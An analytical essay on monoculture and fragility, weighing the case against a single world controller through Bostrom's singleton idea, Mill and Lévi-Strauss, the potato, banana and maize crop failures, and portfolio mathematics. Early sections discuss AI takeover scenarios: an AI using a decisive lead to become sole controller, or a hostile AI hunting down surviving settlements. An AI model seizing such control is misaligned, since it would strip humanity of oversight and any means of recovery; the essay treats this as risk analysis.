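# Monoculture and the Fragility of a Uniform Civilization: The Argument from Crops, Ecosystems and Portfolios

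## The argument that a uniform civilization is fragile

A monoculture is a field or region where farmers grow a single variety of one crop. It is cheap to plant and harvest, but a disease that can kill one of the plants can usually kill them all, which is how Ireland lost its potatoes in the 1840s and the banana trade lost its main export variety a century later. Some writers argue that human societies run the same risk. They think a disaster could destroy a civilization that relied on one set of methods or lived under one ruler, while part of a more varied world would survive it. The argument now comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence, because a sufficiently advanced AI system might let one actor direct the whole world.

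Proponents tend to compress all this into a remark about eggs and baskets. In full it has five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion:

1. Under one controller, societies become alike in respects that matter to their survival.
2. Societies that are alike in those respects fail from the same causes.
3. Such a cause will come sooner or later. It may be an outside event such as a plague, or it may be the controller's own error.
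4. When it comes, nothing outside remains that could limit the damage or start a recovery.
5. The expected loss is therefore greater than it would be among independent societies, even if each of those is worse run.

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose ten societies each have a one in ten chance of collapsing in any given century. If they collapse independently, one falls per century on average. If they are exact copies facing the same threats, all ten collapse together about once in a thousand years, which also averages one per century. So similarity alone does not raise the expected loss if one counts only the societies that fall. But it does affect recovery, because nine surviving neighbours can send seed, settlers and know-how to the tenth, whereas nobody is left to help if all ten collapse. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on premise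 4, the absence of outside help. The clause about worse-run societies makes premise 5 even harder to establish, since badly run societies presumably collapse more often.

### The single controller

The usual definition of a single controller comes from *What is a Singleton?* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). He uses "singleton" for any arrangement of the world that has "a single decision-making agency" at the top. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Part of premise 4 is therefore true by definition, because where a single controller exists, no independent society is close enough to interfere. The definition leaves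 open whether recovery could begin from within.

A single controller could be, for example, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans, according to Bostrom. The machine gets most of the attention today because AI offers a fairly direct route to sole control. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum devoted largely to AI risk, describes the same outcome after an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. The entry adds that such a system need not support a civilization and might destroy the one it took over.

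AI also removes some old limits on domination. Alexander's empire broke up after his death, and every human ruler has had to work through other people, who can refuse or conspire. Software does not age, and its owner can copy it exactly. Exact copying makes premise 1 more plausible, at least for the work the copies do. The absence of aging bears on premise 4, because a bad regime can change when one ruler succeeds another. Bostrom thinks a single controller with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever.

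His case against creating one contains most of what later writers repeat. Small states can turn bad too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a divided world, several things limit the damage when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and none of them would work against a bad singleton. The state's rivals may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may leave. Techniques from elsewhere filter in, and more flourishing societies give reformers and revolutionaries a model.

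Bostrom does not oppose a single controller, despite these dangers. He argues that it could solve coordination problems that independent states may be unable to solve, such as arms races with weapons that could cause extinction, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually arise. He also rejects premise 1 as a general rule, because a single controller "need not be monolithic". It could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it as a precaution.

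That reply is weaker than it looks. Internal variety would help against a crop failure, a plague or a bad economic theory, since some regions would escape. It would help much less if the controller went wrong, because the variety would depend on the controller's permission.

### Monoculture and single point of failure

The argument often merges two different weaknesses, monoculture and a single point of failure. In a monoculture, many units share a trait that determines whether they survive a given threat, though they need not depend on a central part. A single point of failure is one part on which all the others depend, however varied those others are.

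Suppose a hundred self-governing towns have all copied one bridge design that cannot withstand a certain kind of wind. One storm system can destroy all the bridges, even though no town rules the others and no town's mistake can bring down another's bridge. These towns have a monoculture but no single point of failure. Now suppose the towns in a valley have different bridges, crops and laws but draw their water from one dam. They have a single point of failure despite their variety. If they instead use identical pumps run from one control room, they have both weaknesses, because either a hidden flaw in the pumps or one wrong command can stop the water everywhere.

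The remedies differ as well. Buying several makes of pump deals with the hidden flaw but leaves the valley as dependent on the control room as before. Building a second control room helps if the first one burns down, but not if both run the same faulty program, since they will issue the same wrong command at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several units fail from one shared cause.

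Premises 1 and 2 are about likeness and describe a monoculture, while the controller's own error, in premise 3, is a single point of failure. Showing that a ruling AI system would tolerate many ways of life therefore answers the worry about likeness but not the worry about error. Dividing power among five AI systems would remove the single point of failure, but if the five were near copies of one another, the monoculture would remain.

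Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both central control and uniformity without it. He allows that a singleton could form by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold basically the same values. Those values and everyone who held them would then count as one agency. When discussing fragility, it is clearer to call such a world a monoculture without a controller, because its members would share blind spots but there would be no central office to capture or corrupt.

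### From Mill to the AI forums

The older versions of the argument are mostly about monoculture, and about stagnation more than collapse. John Stuart Mill's *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being* (1859), the third chapter of *On Liberty*, holds that Europe is "wholly indebted to this plurality of paths" for its progress. Individuals, classes and nations pursued different ways of life. Each would have liked to force the others to follow its own, but such attempts rarely succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good that the others had found. Mill also argues that we generally first notice the faults of our own type, and the chance of combining its advantages with those of another, when we meet someone unlike us, so a people made all alike loses that means of noticing its errors.

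Mill's warning example was China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years because its institutions impressed one set of maxims on every mind. Few historians would now accept that picture, but his comparison with Europe is still useful. He thought that public opinion in Europe was doing without organisation what the Chinese state did with it, so he saw that uniformity can arise with or without a central authority. He also saw that a uniform society can still change. Custom in modern Europe, he wrote, permits change "provided all change together", which is a fair description of correlation.

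Mill comes close to describing fragility in the modern sense only once. He writes that beliefs people hold merely by tradition "would not resist the smallest shock from anything really alive", and that a civilization made of them might die out as the Byzantine Empire did. He does not develop the point, and mainly predicts a slow loss of energy.

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss (1952), in *Race et Histoire*, extended the argument from individuals to whole cultures. UNESCO commissioned the book for its campaign against racial prejudice, according to an essay by Lopes Williams, who works on French social thought. Lévi-Strauss wanted to explain the rare bursts of invention in human history without ranking peoples by talent, so he compared cultures to roulette players. A gambler who bets only on long runs of consecutive numbers will almost certainly go broke. Several gamblers who play at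 different tables and pool their results do better, because a player who has drawn 21 and 22 is more likely to find a 23 on one of ten wheels than on a single wheel. Lévi-Strauss argued that cultures pool their results in the same way when they trade, migrate, borrow and fight, and that their chance of building up a civilization depends on how many cultures there are and how much they differ.

In the model, the gamblers benefit from independent draws. Ten identical roulette wheels serve them as well as ten different ones, as long as each wheel spins independently. Difference between cultures matters because similar cultures tend to produce the same inventions and miss the same ones. The model also concerns the chance of a lucky combination, whereas the fragility argument concerns the chance of a shared disaster. Lévi-Strauss wanted cultures in contact and called solitude the one real misfortune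 that can befall a human group, but someone who fears a shared disaster has reason to want them somewhat apart.

Lévi-Strauss sees a difficulty in his own position. The longer cultures collaborate, the more alike they become, and the less each has left to contribute. New social divisions or new partners can slow the process, but only for a time. He suggests that the rise of hostile political systems could perhaps renew the differences indefinitely and so preserve a disequilibrium between cultures. Humanity's biological and cultural survival, he says, depends on that disequilibrium. This is a much stronger claim than anything in the casino model, and he offers little to support it. The closest he comes to a case is the Americas before Columbus, where peoples had had less time to grow apart than in the Old World. He thinks their rigid and weakly diversified organisation probably explains why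 they collapsed before a handful of conquerors.

That passage leaves out the epidemics that came with the Europeans, which killed far more people than the conquerors did. The epidemics fit the crop comparison better than Lévi-Strauss's explanation does, because whole populations had never been exposed to the same diseases. Lopes Williams finds a similar gap in Lévi-Strauss's later work. He treated the merging of two bands of the Nambikwara people in Brazil as an illustration of kinship rules, although his own 1943 article had shown that epidemics made such mergers necessary.

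Lévi-Strauss uses the farming image in his travel memoir, *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), in a passage that MIT's 1995 course *Global Culture* later assigned for students to dispute. "Mankind has opted for monoculture", he writes, and is producing a mass civilization the way farmers produce beetroot. He compares earlier civilization to a delicate plant grown in a few sheltered plots, surrounded by vigorous wild species that could "vary and revitalize the cultivated stock". Plant breeders would recognise the wild species as an outside reserve, and their disappearance is another form of premise 4. But Lévi-Strauss is lamenting the boredom of having the same dish every day, and he does not predict that the beetroot will die. Half a century later, in a lecture for UNESCO's sixtieth anniversary, he went further and maintained that cultural and biological diversity are phenomena of the same type.

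More recent writers have tried to turn the intuition into a strategy. One proposal from the effective altruism community, called "mitigation through modularity", is to decorrelate existential risks (those that threaten humanity's whole future) instead of making the catastrophes less probable. Its model is a kind of butterfly that lives in small groups on separate meadows. A storm can wipe out any one group, but occasionally a stray butterfly reaches an empty meadow and starts a new one. If the meadows were completely cut off from each other, disasters would eventually wipe out every group and the species would go extinct. Separation therefore protects the species only if survivors can resettle empty meadows faster than new disasters empty them, a condition that the analogy of eggs in separate baskets leaves out.

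The proposal also treats each risk separately, because a difference that protects against one threat may be useless against another. A city meant to outlast a pandemic needs strict control over who and what enters, while a city meant to outlast a nuclear winter needs food that grows without sunlight. The author expects the approach to be at least somewhat effective against asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics, but to fail against an AI system with aims hostile to ours. He found only two ideas for escaping such a system, a spacecraft too fast to catch and one disguised as an asteroid, and thought neither was promising. This weakens the crop comparison as an argument against a dominant AI, which, unlike a potato blight, could pursue survivors from one settlement to the next. He does, however, list a lasting human tyranny among the risks the approach might reduce.

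On AI risk forums, the argument usually appears as a case for having several AI systems instead of one. Some contributors argue that fragmented power makes the world less efficient but more resilient, because no small group can dominate or destroy it. Others point out that having several advanced systems raises the odds that at least one has good aims, but also the odds that at least one has bad aims. Which matters more depends on whether one good system can protect everyone or one bad system can ruin everyone, and the crop comparison doesn't help decide this.

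One participant in such a debate listed three worries about a world under a single controller. First, its government might become corrupt or sclerotic. Second, societies seem to have improved through cultural evolution, which requires a population of separate cultures. The economist Robin Hanson has developed this idea into a theory of cultural drift. Third, the participant admitted to "vague instincts towards diversity being good and less fragile than homogeneity or centralisation". The first worry concerns a single point of failure, and the second is close to Mill's. Only the third concerns fragility in general, and there the participant does not distinguish homogeneity from centralisation, although a world can have either without the other.

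## How uniform crops failed: potato, banana and maize

The best evidence for the instinct that sameness is dangerous comes from farming. Writers who cite it usually mean one of three crop failures: the Irish potato in the 1840s, the Gros Michel banana in the 1950s or American maize in 1970. The plants were uniform in a different way each time, and the harm ranged from about a million deaths to a single season of high maize prices, though writers tend to tell all three as the same story.

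Crop scientists call the danger genetic vulnerability. *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, applies the term to a crop that is "uniformly susceptible" to some pest, disease or environmental hazard because of its genes. The risk rises with the area farmers plant and with how uniform the plants are in the trait that controls susceptibility. It is higher still if the disease spreads easily and the weather favours it. The plants' other genes may matter very little. Plants that differ in almost every other respect may all be susceptible because they share one gene, and identical plants may all be resistant.

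### The Irish potato

By the early 1840s two-fifths of the Irish ate little except potatoes, and another two-fifths relied on them for at least half their food. People now associate the famine with the Lumper, a knobbly white potato that gave huge yields even on poor, wet ground. Farmers grow potatoes from tubers, or pieces of them, instead of seed, so the Lumpers were all clones, almost identical genetically.

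*Phytophthora infestans*, a microbe that resembles a fungus, causes late blight, which rots potato leaves and tubers. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda trace its route in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*. It appeared in the United States in 1843, possibly from Mexico or South America, and observers first noticed it in Europe in June 1845, near Courtrai in Belgium. Within weeks it was in the Netherlands, northern France and the nearest parts of England. It reached eastern Ireland after mid-August and the rest of the island about a month later.

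Belgium lost almost 90% of its potatoes in 1845, while Ireland lost only about 30%, mainly because the blight arrived there some weeks later, according to RTÉ's *Between two worlds*. In 1846 Irish yields were about 88% below normal, which left barely enough tubers, if that, to plant for the following year. Blight cut the harvest again in 1848.

Vanhaute and colleagues put the Irish death toll at about one million, or one person in eight. *The Continental Famine* gives a lower figure of about 600,000 excess deaths and adds that some 1.3 million people emigrated between 1846 and 1851. Most of the victims died of typhus, dysentery and other diseases that spread among hungry people, and few died of starvation itself.

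Countries that grew potatoes other than the Lumper did not keep most of their crop, as the estimates of Vanhaute and colleagues show. This is evidence that the Lumper was not the main cause, although the popular lesson is that all this happened because Ireland had planted a single variety. National figures from the period are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large.

| | Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | Change in potato yield, 1845 | Change in potato yield, 1846 | Death rate in 1847 compared with the early 1840s |
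|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about −30% | about −88% | more than three times as high |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | −87% | −43% | 30% higher |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | −71% | −56% | 32% higher |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | −47% | about 40% higher |
| France | 0.5 kg | −20% | −19% | 4–5% higher |

Belgium lost as large a share of its potatoes in 1845 as Ireland did in 1846. Yet it had perhaps 40,000–50,000 excess deaths between 1846 and 1848, about 1% of its population.

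These losses also show that the main Belgian potato varieties had no effective resistance to the blight. The country's yield fell by 87% in 1845, so any fully resistant varieties that yielded normally that year could have supplied at most 13% of the usual crop. Some potatoes may well have suffered less than others.

The likely reason is that European potatoes had developed without exposure to the disease, so nothing had weeded out the susceptible plants. The National Academies list late blight among several great epidemics that began when a disease moved to a region where the crop had developed in its absence. An imported fungus virtually destroyed the American chestnut in the same way, although the trees varied a good deal genetically. The committee calls such cases unusual, but they show that genetic variety does not always protect plants from disease. A mixture of varieties slows a disease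 only if some of them resist it, and a mixture of the potatoes available in 1845 would probably have rotted too.

Dependence on the potato explains much more. If everyone's daily ration had shrunk in proportion to the national yield, the average Belgian or Dutch person would have lost about half a kilogram of potatoes a day in 1845, and the average Prussian about the same in 1846. The average Irish person would have lost more than 1.8 kilograms a day in 1846, and Irish labourers, who ate about one and a half times the average, nearly 2.8 kilograms. This estimate is crude because it ignores imports, seed potatoes and what farmers fed to livestock, but it shows why similar percentage falls in yield had such different consequences.

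Potatoes supplied only 10–30% of the calories in an average continental diet, and most of the rest came from bread. Most of the continent therefore got through the bad potato harvest of 1845 with hardship but no famine. Most of the deaths came after 1846, when the rye harvest fell by 50% in Belgium, 47% in the Netherlands and 43% in Prussia. By comparison, the Dutch rye harvest was never more than 34% below normal between 1852 and 1913. Having a second staple protected people from the potato failure until the rye harvest failed too.

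Relief policy also differed. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845, and its imports of bread grain doubled and then trebled. In the worst-hit parts of Flanders, about two-fifths of the people received aid from their communes. The British government relied on free trade and wanted to remake Irish rural society as well as relieve it. In 1847, while the famine continued, it drastically cut smallholders' entitlement to relief. Free trade cannot be the whole explanation, since the Dutch government was almost as committed to it. Some historians nevertheless regard the denial of food to people who could not pay as by far the main cause of the deaths. Others think the shortage was too great for any government of the time to make up. Vanhaute and colleagues do not settle that dispute, but they insist that the British authorities had real choices.

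The Scottish Highlands come closest to a controlled comparison with Ireland. Highlanders ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish, lost about 80% of the crop in 1846 and lived under the same government in London. Yet deaths rose only from late 1846 to early 1847. Devine, in the chapter on Scotland in the same volume, points out that fewer people were at risk and that Highland farming depended less on one crop. Highlanders could also look for temporary work in the industrial Lowlands. Their landlords, who had income from sheep, helped with food, jobs and lower rents, and the Free Church organised private aid. Many Irish landlords were absent or close to ruin, and they often evicted their tenants.

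Flanders had similar protections. Vanhaute's *So worthy an example to Ireland* describes small household farms alongside an extensive rural flax industry, which gave many families more than one source of income. The flax trade was also in crisis in the 1840s, and Flanders suffered badly, but village institutions and local elites absorbed part of the shock. Vanhaute and colleagues doubt that national governments' measures achieved much anywhere, and give more credit to local institutions, which Ireland largely lacked.

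The choice of potato variety is therefore the weakest explanation for the Irish famine. The blight was deadly because the Irish poor depended on one food, and the failures of relief increased the death toll. Planting five kinds of potato would have left the poor just as dependent on the crop, whereas a field of oats and some money for bread would have helped even if every potato in the country had been a Lumper.

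### One banana after another

The Gros Michel banana is a better example of a crop that failed because its plants were alike. It has three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two, which makes it almost seedless. Growers therefore propagate it by replanting its shoots and underground stems. The French naturalist Nicolas Baudin brought a few stems from Southeast Asia to Martinique, and Jean François Pouyat took the variety from there to Jamaica in 1835. Banana companies later planted it on a huge scale in Honduras, Costa Rica and elsewhere in Central America. Its thick peel and tight bunches made it easy to ship, and it was the main export banana in Europe and North America until the 1950s.

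Panama disease, a wilt, ended the dominance of Gros Michel. The fungus that causes it, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, lives in the soil, enters a banana plant through its roots and blocks the vessels that carry water. It has several strains, called races, that attack different varieties, and race 1 kills Gros Michel. The fungus can survive in the ground for decades after the plants die, so replanting the same variety on the same land does not work.

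The exporters abandoned infected plantations and cleared new ones. This worked for a while, much as the butterflies outlive storms by settling empty meadows. But the exporters planted the same clone each time, and the fungus travelled with planting material, muddy tools and water. By the 1950s it had destroyed vast tracts of Gros Michel. During the 1960s the exporters switched to Cavendish, a group of closely related bananas that resist race 1.

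Farmers in Central America still grow Gros Michel on land that the fungus has not reached, but it failed as the basis of an export industry, which needs enormous plantings and a steady supply every year. That fits the National Academies' account of vulnerability, in which the area planted with a susceptible variety matters as well as its susceptibility. The failure caused nothing like the Irish famine. Plantation companies and their workers bore the losses, while shoppers in rich countries had plenty of other food and were sold a different variety of banana.

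But Cavendish plants are also clones. The switch removed the weakness to race 1 but left the crop uniform, so the industry depended on no strain of the fungus ever overcoming Cavendish. Tropical race 4 kills Cavendish, and it spread through Asian plantations before reaching the Americas. Fruit Today's *Ecuador confirms presence of Fusarium TR4* dates the first confirmed Latin American case to 2019, in Colombia, and reports major damage since then in Colombia, Venezuela and Peru.

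Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, is the latest country to confirm Tropical race 4 (TR4). According to EPPO's *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026), a notice from the European plant health organisation, the outbreak was first suspected in September 2025 on a seven-hectare farm in El Oro province, and laboratory tests confirmed the fungus in December. Ecuador declared an emergency for an initial six months, according to the IPPC (2025), the international plant protection body, and the agriculture ministry announced that it had contained the outbreak. FreshFruitPortal's *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates contingency plan* then reported an infected plant on the property next door. The second case is so close to the first that the outbreak may still be contained, but it shows how hard it is to confine a soil fungus to one farm.

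Costa Rica and Mexico still had no known cases of the disease when the industry was preparing for an April 2026 meeting in Mexico, according to Fructidor's *International banana industry prepares for 2026 meeting in Mexico*. The organisers planned strict precautions to keep it out. These precautions matter because Latin America and the Caribbean supply about 80% of the world's banana exports, as FreshPlaza's *Banana crisis escalates after TR4 has been confirmed in Ecuador* estimates.

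No replacement for Cavendish is ready yet for the export trade. FreshPlaza's *Fusarium TR4 phytosanitary alert in Ecuador triggers emergency protocols* stated after the Ecuadorian announcement that growers had neither a chemical control nor a resistant commercial variety. AgroLatam reports that Peru is testing candidates, and the exporter Fresh Del Monte is working on resistant bananas but warns that solutions on this scale take time. The difficulty is partly commercial, because only a few of the world's thousands of banana varieties can stand large-scale growing and long-distance transport, according to an undated National Geographic assessment quoted by The Tico Times. Exporters in the 1960s could switch to an existing variety with those qualities, but breeders now have to produce one.

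Another resistant clone would help for a while, as Cavendish did, but it would have to withstand more than one disease. In Blue Book Services' *Fresh Del Monte CEO warns of more banana supply chain disruptions*, the company's chief executive says that Costa Rican production was down 22% on the year by August 2025. He attributes most of the loss to black Sigatoka, another fungal disease, which attacks the leaves. FreshPlaza's *Switching to Fairtrade bananas helps growers prevent the spread of TR4*, which promotes Fairtrade bananas and so has a commercial slant, argues that new varieties will not remove the underlying causes of crop disease. The history of Gros Michel supports this claim, because after that variety collapsed, the industry replaced it with Cavendish and kept the same kind of growing system.

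### American maize: many names, one cytoplasm

American maize looked diverse in 1970. Competing companies sold many hybrids under different names, and these differed in many of their genes. But almost all of them shared one inherited component, which farmers had no reason to think about because seed companies used it to save their own labour.

Seed companies make hybrid maize by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the mother line from pollinating itself. For years workers did this by pulling the tassels, the male flowers, off the top of each mother plant. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the material of a cell outside its nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it from its mother. It includes the mitochondria, which have a few genes of their own, and in the Texas type one of these genes prevents the plant from making viable pollen.

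Breeders could transfer this sterility to almost any inbred line. They pollinated a plant that had Texas cytoplasm with the line they wanted, then pollinated the offspring with the same line for several more generations. The nuclear genes then came almost entirely from the desired line, but the Texas cytoplasm remained because maize inherits its cytoplasm from the mother. Hybrids with very different nuclear genes thus ended up with the same mitochondria. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85–90% of the maize in American fields in 1970 contained Texas cytoplasm.

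The gene that blocked pollen also made the plants highly susceptible to race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had previously been a minor disease in the United States. Plants with Texas cytoplasm were also vulnerable to at least one other leaf disease, yellow leaf blight. In the University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), a plant pathologist recalls walking through crossing fields where the female plants, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted and the males hardly at all. He and his colleague Deane Arny then ran a small trial in Wisconsin with inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm caught yellow leaf blight, and the lines without it resisted.

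Don Duvick, then chief maize breeder at the seed company Pioneer, told Minnesota Public Radio's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not realised the Texas type was susceptible to southern corn leaf blight. Yet *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the mutant fungus to 1961, in the Philippines. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, Art Hooker of the University of Illinois also gave a warning in spring 1970, just before the main epidemic. He pointed out that although the many inbred lines in use gave the hybrids some genetic variety, the hybrids shared a single type of cytoplasm.

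*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* rejects the usual verdict that breeders made a catastrophic mistake, and calls the epidemic an unlucky consequence of an advance that made seed production more efficient. The new race of the fungus was "exquisitely virulent" on this one type of cytoplasm, and such a close match between a fungus and a breeder's tool is rare. This is a fair defence against the charge that breeders should have foreseen the particular disease. It is a less convincing defence of planting so much of the crop with one cytoplasm, because a breeder can see that a shared trait exposes every field to the same disease without knowing which disease is coming. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes an earlier example in oats, where breeders introduced a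 gene called *Pc-2* less than 30 years before plants that carried it fell to another fungus of the same group.

According to Bauer, race T spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and nearby states between late February and June 1970. Moist winds then carried enormous numbers of spores to Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri and on into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Some fields were nearly a total loss. Only the western Corn Belt escaped heavy damage, because a drought there slowed the fungus.

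In July 1970, forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels per acre, but by December the estimate had fallen to 71.7. The harvest was about 700 million bushels, or nearly 15%, below the original forecast of 4.8 billion. Drought caused some of the shortfall. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, compares 1970 with 1969 and finds that average yield fell 16%, which he attributes largely to race T. AgWeb's figure of 25% of the crop is well above the other estimates.

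A reader of the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog asked whether people made too much of the 1970 epidemic, since yields dipped further in other years. *Blight is right* (2012), the blog's reply, concedes that some years were worse but argues that bad weather cannot explain the 1970 drop. Darrel Good, an agricultural economist whom the blogger consulted, agreed that blight was the probable cause but knew of no analysis that separated its effect from the weather's. The national figure of about 15% is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of the loss to blight.

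Even so, more calories were lost in 1970 than in the Irish famine, according to Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*. No famine followed, because Americans had other crops, ample incomes and plenty of maize left. The comparison with Ireland shows that the size of a crop failure is a poor predictor of how many people it will kill.

The recovery was fast, and partly lucky. Every male-sterile line needs a fertile counterpart, with the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm, to supply the pollen that keeps the line going. Seed companies therefore already had resistant versions of their lines. They could multiply these and go back to removing tassels by hand, but producing enough seed for the whole country took more than one winter, so many farmers still had to plant susceptible maize in 1971. Growers did get somewhat more of the resistant seed than expected, and a relatively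 large share of it went to the areas the blight had hit hardest.

The 1971 harvest nevertheless broke the record for yield, which Bauer attributes mostly to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus while the ears developed. About 55% of the Corn Belt's maize area had slight or mild infection, and less than 20% had more severe infection. Warmer, wetter weather could have caused a second bad year. By 1972 the seed industry had completed a full production cycle with the resistant lines, and the average yield was 10% higher than in any earlier year, as Pataky notes.

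The epidemic prompted American scientists to check other crops. The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) warned that plant breeding had narrowed the genetic base of the country's agriculture and recommended broadening it. In 1969, two varieties covered 96% of the pea area, and four covered 72% of the potato area. Six inbred lines accounted for 71% of the maize crop, and most hybrids also shared the same cytoplasm.

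An unusually good test of the whole idea came from the report's warning that much of the American dry bean crop rested on a dangerously small genetic base. Adams, one of the report's contributors, measured how similar the bean varieties were in 36 chemical and agronomic traits. He then used the area under each variety to calculate how uniform the crop was in each state, assuming that a disease would adapt faster to a more uniform crop. In 1977 he concluded that pinto beans ran the highest risk. Within five growing seasons an epidemic of rust, a fungal disease, struck the pinto fields of Colorado and Wyoming, the two states at greatest risk. The region lost 25–50% of its yield in 1981 and 1982. The National Academies call this a unique case of an accurate prediction, so it does not prove that such forecasts are generally reliable, but it does show that uniformity can be measured before a disaster.

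Progress in maize is harder to judge. The six most popular inbred lines fell from 71% of the crop in 1969 to 43% in 1980, and most breeders no longer saw genetic vulnerability as a serious concern. But the geneticist Smith compared the enzymes of 138 commercial hybrids from 1986 with those of hybrids from 1981 and found no change in overall diversity. Many hybrids with different names still came from a few closely related lines. Counting products can therefore overstate diversity, in maize as in software from rival brands that runs on the same code. A buyer who spread an order over ten seed companies in 1970 would most likely still have planted nearly all the fields with maize that had the same cytoplasm.

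### Seed collections as an outside reserve

Maize growers recovered quickly because resistant versions of their own lines were available. When no such version exists, breeders must search for resistance in less closely related plants. Governments and research institutes keep seed from old varieties, local varieties and wild relatives of crops for this purpose. These collections are a reserve outside the farms, holding plants that farmers no longer grow.

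Breeders used seed collections to develop beans resistant to rust, a fungal disease. After the epidemic of 1981–1982, the US Department of Agriculture assigned one of its plant pathologists to the disease. By 1988 researchers had identified 70 races of the fungus and tested 1,118 bean samples from the department's collection for susceptibility. Latin American beans, which an international research centre had screened, proved especially valuable. Breeders went on to release two lines of pinto bean resistant to 33 of the races. By then farmers had several varieties to choose from, but susceptible ones still covered 40% of the pinto area in parts of three states.

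Breeding a new variety from plants in a collection takes time. Breeders complain that many samples come without reliable information about their traits, so they have to grow large numbers more or less blindly to find a useful gene. Old and wild plants also carry unwanted genes, and breeders have to cross them repeatedly with modern varieties before farmers will accept the result. Breeders therefore prefer to work with their own best lines and turn to the collections mainly when those lines fail. In the 1980s less than 1% of American hybrid maize had any known ancestry outside North America.

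A rescued gene also doesn't work forever. Rice breeders took a gene for resistance to grassy stunt virus from a wild rice, *Oryza nivara*, and planted it widely in Asia. After about a decade, a new form of the virus overcame the resistance. Breeders then have to find another gene in the reserve, which must be large and varied enough to contain one. But modern varieties have been so successful that farmers have abandoned the local ones that collectors gather for seed banks. Plant breeders have a real reason to care about the wild plants around cultivated plots, whether or not Lévi-Strauss was right to use them as a picture of culture.

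Duvick argued that the American maize industry had built several protections of this kind. Companies replaced their varieties every few years, watched for new diseases, kept many advanced lines in reserve and could bring in seed from anywhere in the world. All four depend on money and organisation, and the same degree of uniformity is more dangerous where nobody can replace the seed in time. By the 1980s Kenya relied heavily on a few improved maize varieties, and the National Academies doubted that its state-controlled seed industry could respond quickly if the varieties' resistance failed.

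Where replacement is quick, uniformity may be worth its risks. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* reports that American maize yields grew by an average of 3% a year for half a century. Better varieties account for about half of such gains, according to the National Academies. That growth outweighs the loss of 15% of one harvest, provided that the next harvests recover. However, breeders used Texas cytoplasm to make seed cheaper to produce, not to raise yields. They could have kept nearly all of the gains in yield while using several types of cytoplasm, or none that caused sterility.

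For the argument about civilization, the maize epidemic is the strongest evidence that systems with different names can fail together from a hidden cause they share. The banana case suggests that a uniform system is likely to return after it fails, because whoever rebuilds it will want the same efficiency. Ireland shows that the harm depends heavily on what people can fall back on, and very little on how many kinds of potato they grow. None of these failures was total, because maize growers had fertile versions of their sterile lines, the banana companies had the Cavendish variety, and more than a million Irish people could emigrate. The claim that a world under one controller would have no such alternatives needs other evidence.

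## What the mathematics of diversification proves

The modern theory of diversification began in finance. In *Portfolio Selection*, the economist Harry Markowitz (1952) pointed out that investors who cared only about expected return would have no reason to diversify. They would put all their money into the security with the highest expected return, since no mixture could beat it. Yet diversification was common and plainly sensible, so he argued that investors should also treat variance as undesirable.

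Variance is the average squared distance between a result and its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the size of a typical swing in ordinary units. Suppose an investor divides money equally among N holdings, each with standard deviation s, and any two of them have correlation r. Markowitz's general formula adds up one term for every pairing of holdings, including each holding with itself. The N pairings of a holding with itself contribute s²/N² each, and the N(N − 1) pairings of different holdings contribute rs²/N² each. The total is:

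variance = s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)

If ten holdings each have a standard deviation of 20% and are uncorrelated, the portfolio's standard deviation is 6.3%. If their correlation is 0.5, it is 14.8%, and adding more holdings barely helps. As N grows, the terms in 1/N vanish but rs² remains, so the standard deviation can't fall below 14.1%, which two uncorrelated holdings would achieve. Markowitz, in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), calls the rule behind this limit the "law of the average covariance".

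The formula applies to any quantities that can be added, including share prices and salmon runs, and it shows why the number of holdings can be a misleading measure of diversification. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities would be less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. American maize growers had the same problem in 1970, because their crops tended to fail together.

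Diversification is not always best, however. Markowitz allowed that one security might have such a high yield and low variance compared with all the others that an investor should hold only that one. Supporters of a single controller can argue that a good controller would be like that security. The mathematics does not rule this out, so the dispute is partly about how good a controller would be.

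### From unsteady returns to total loss

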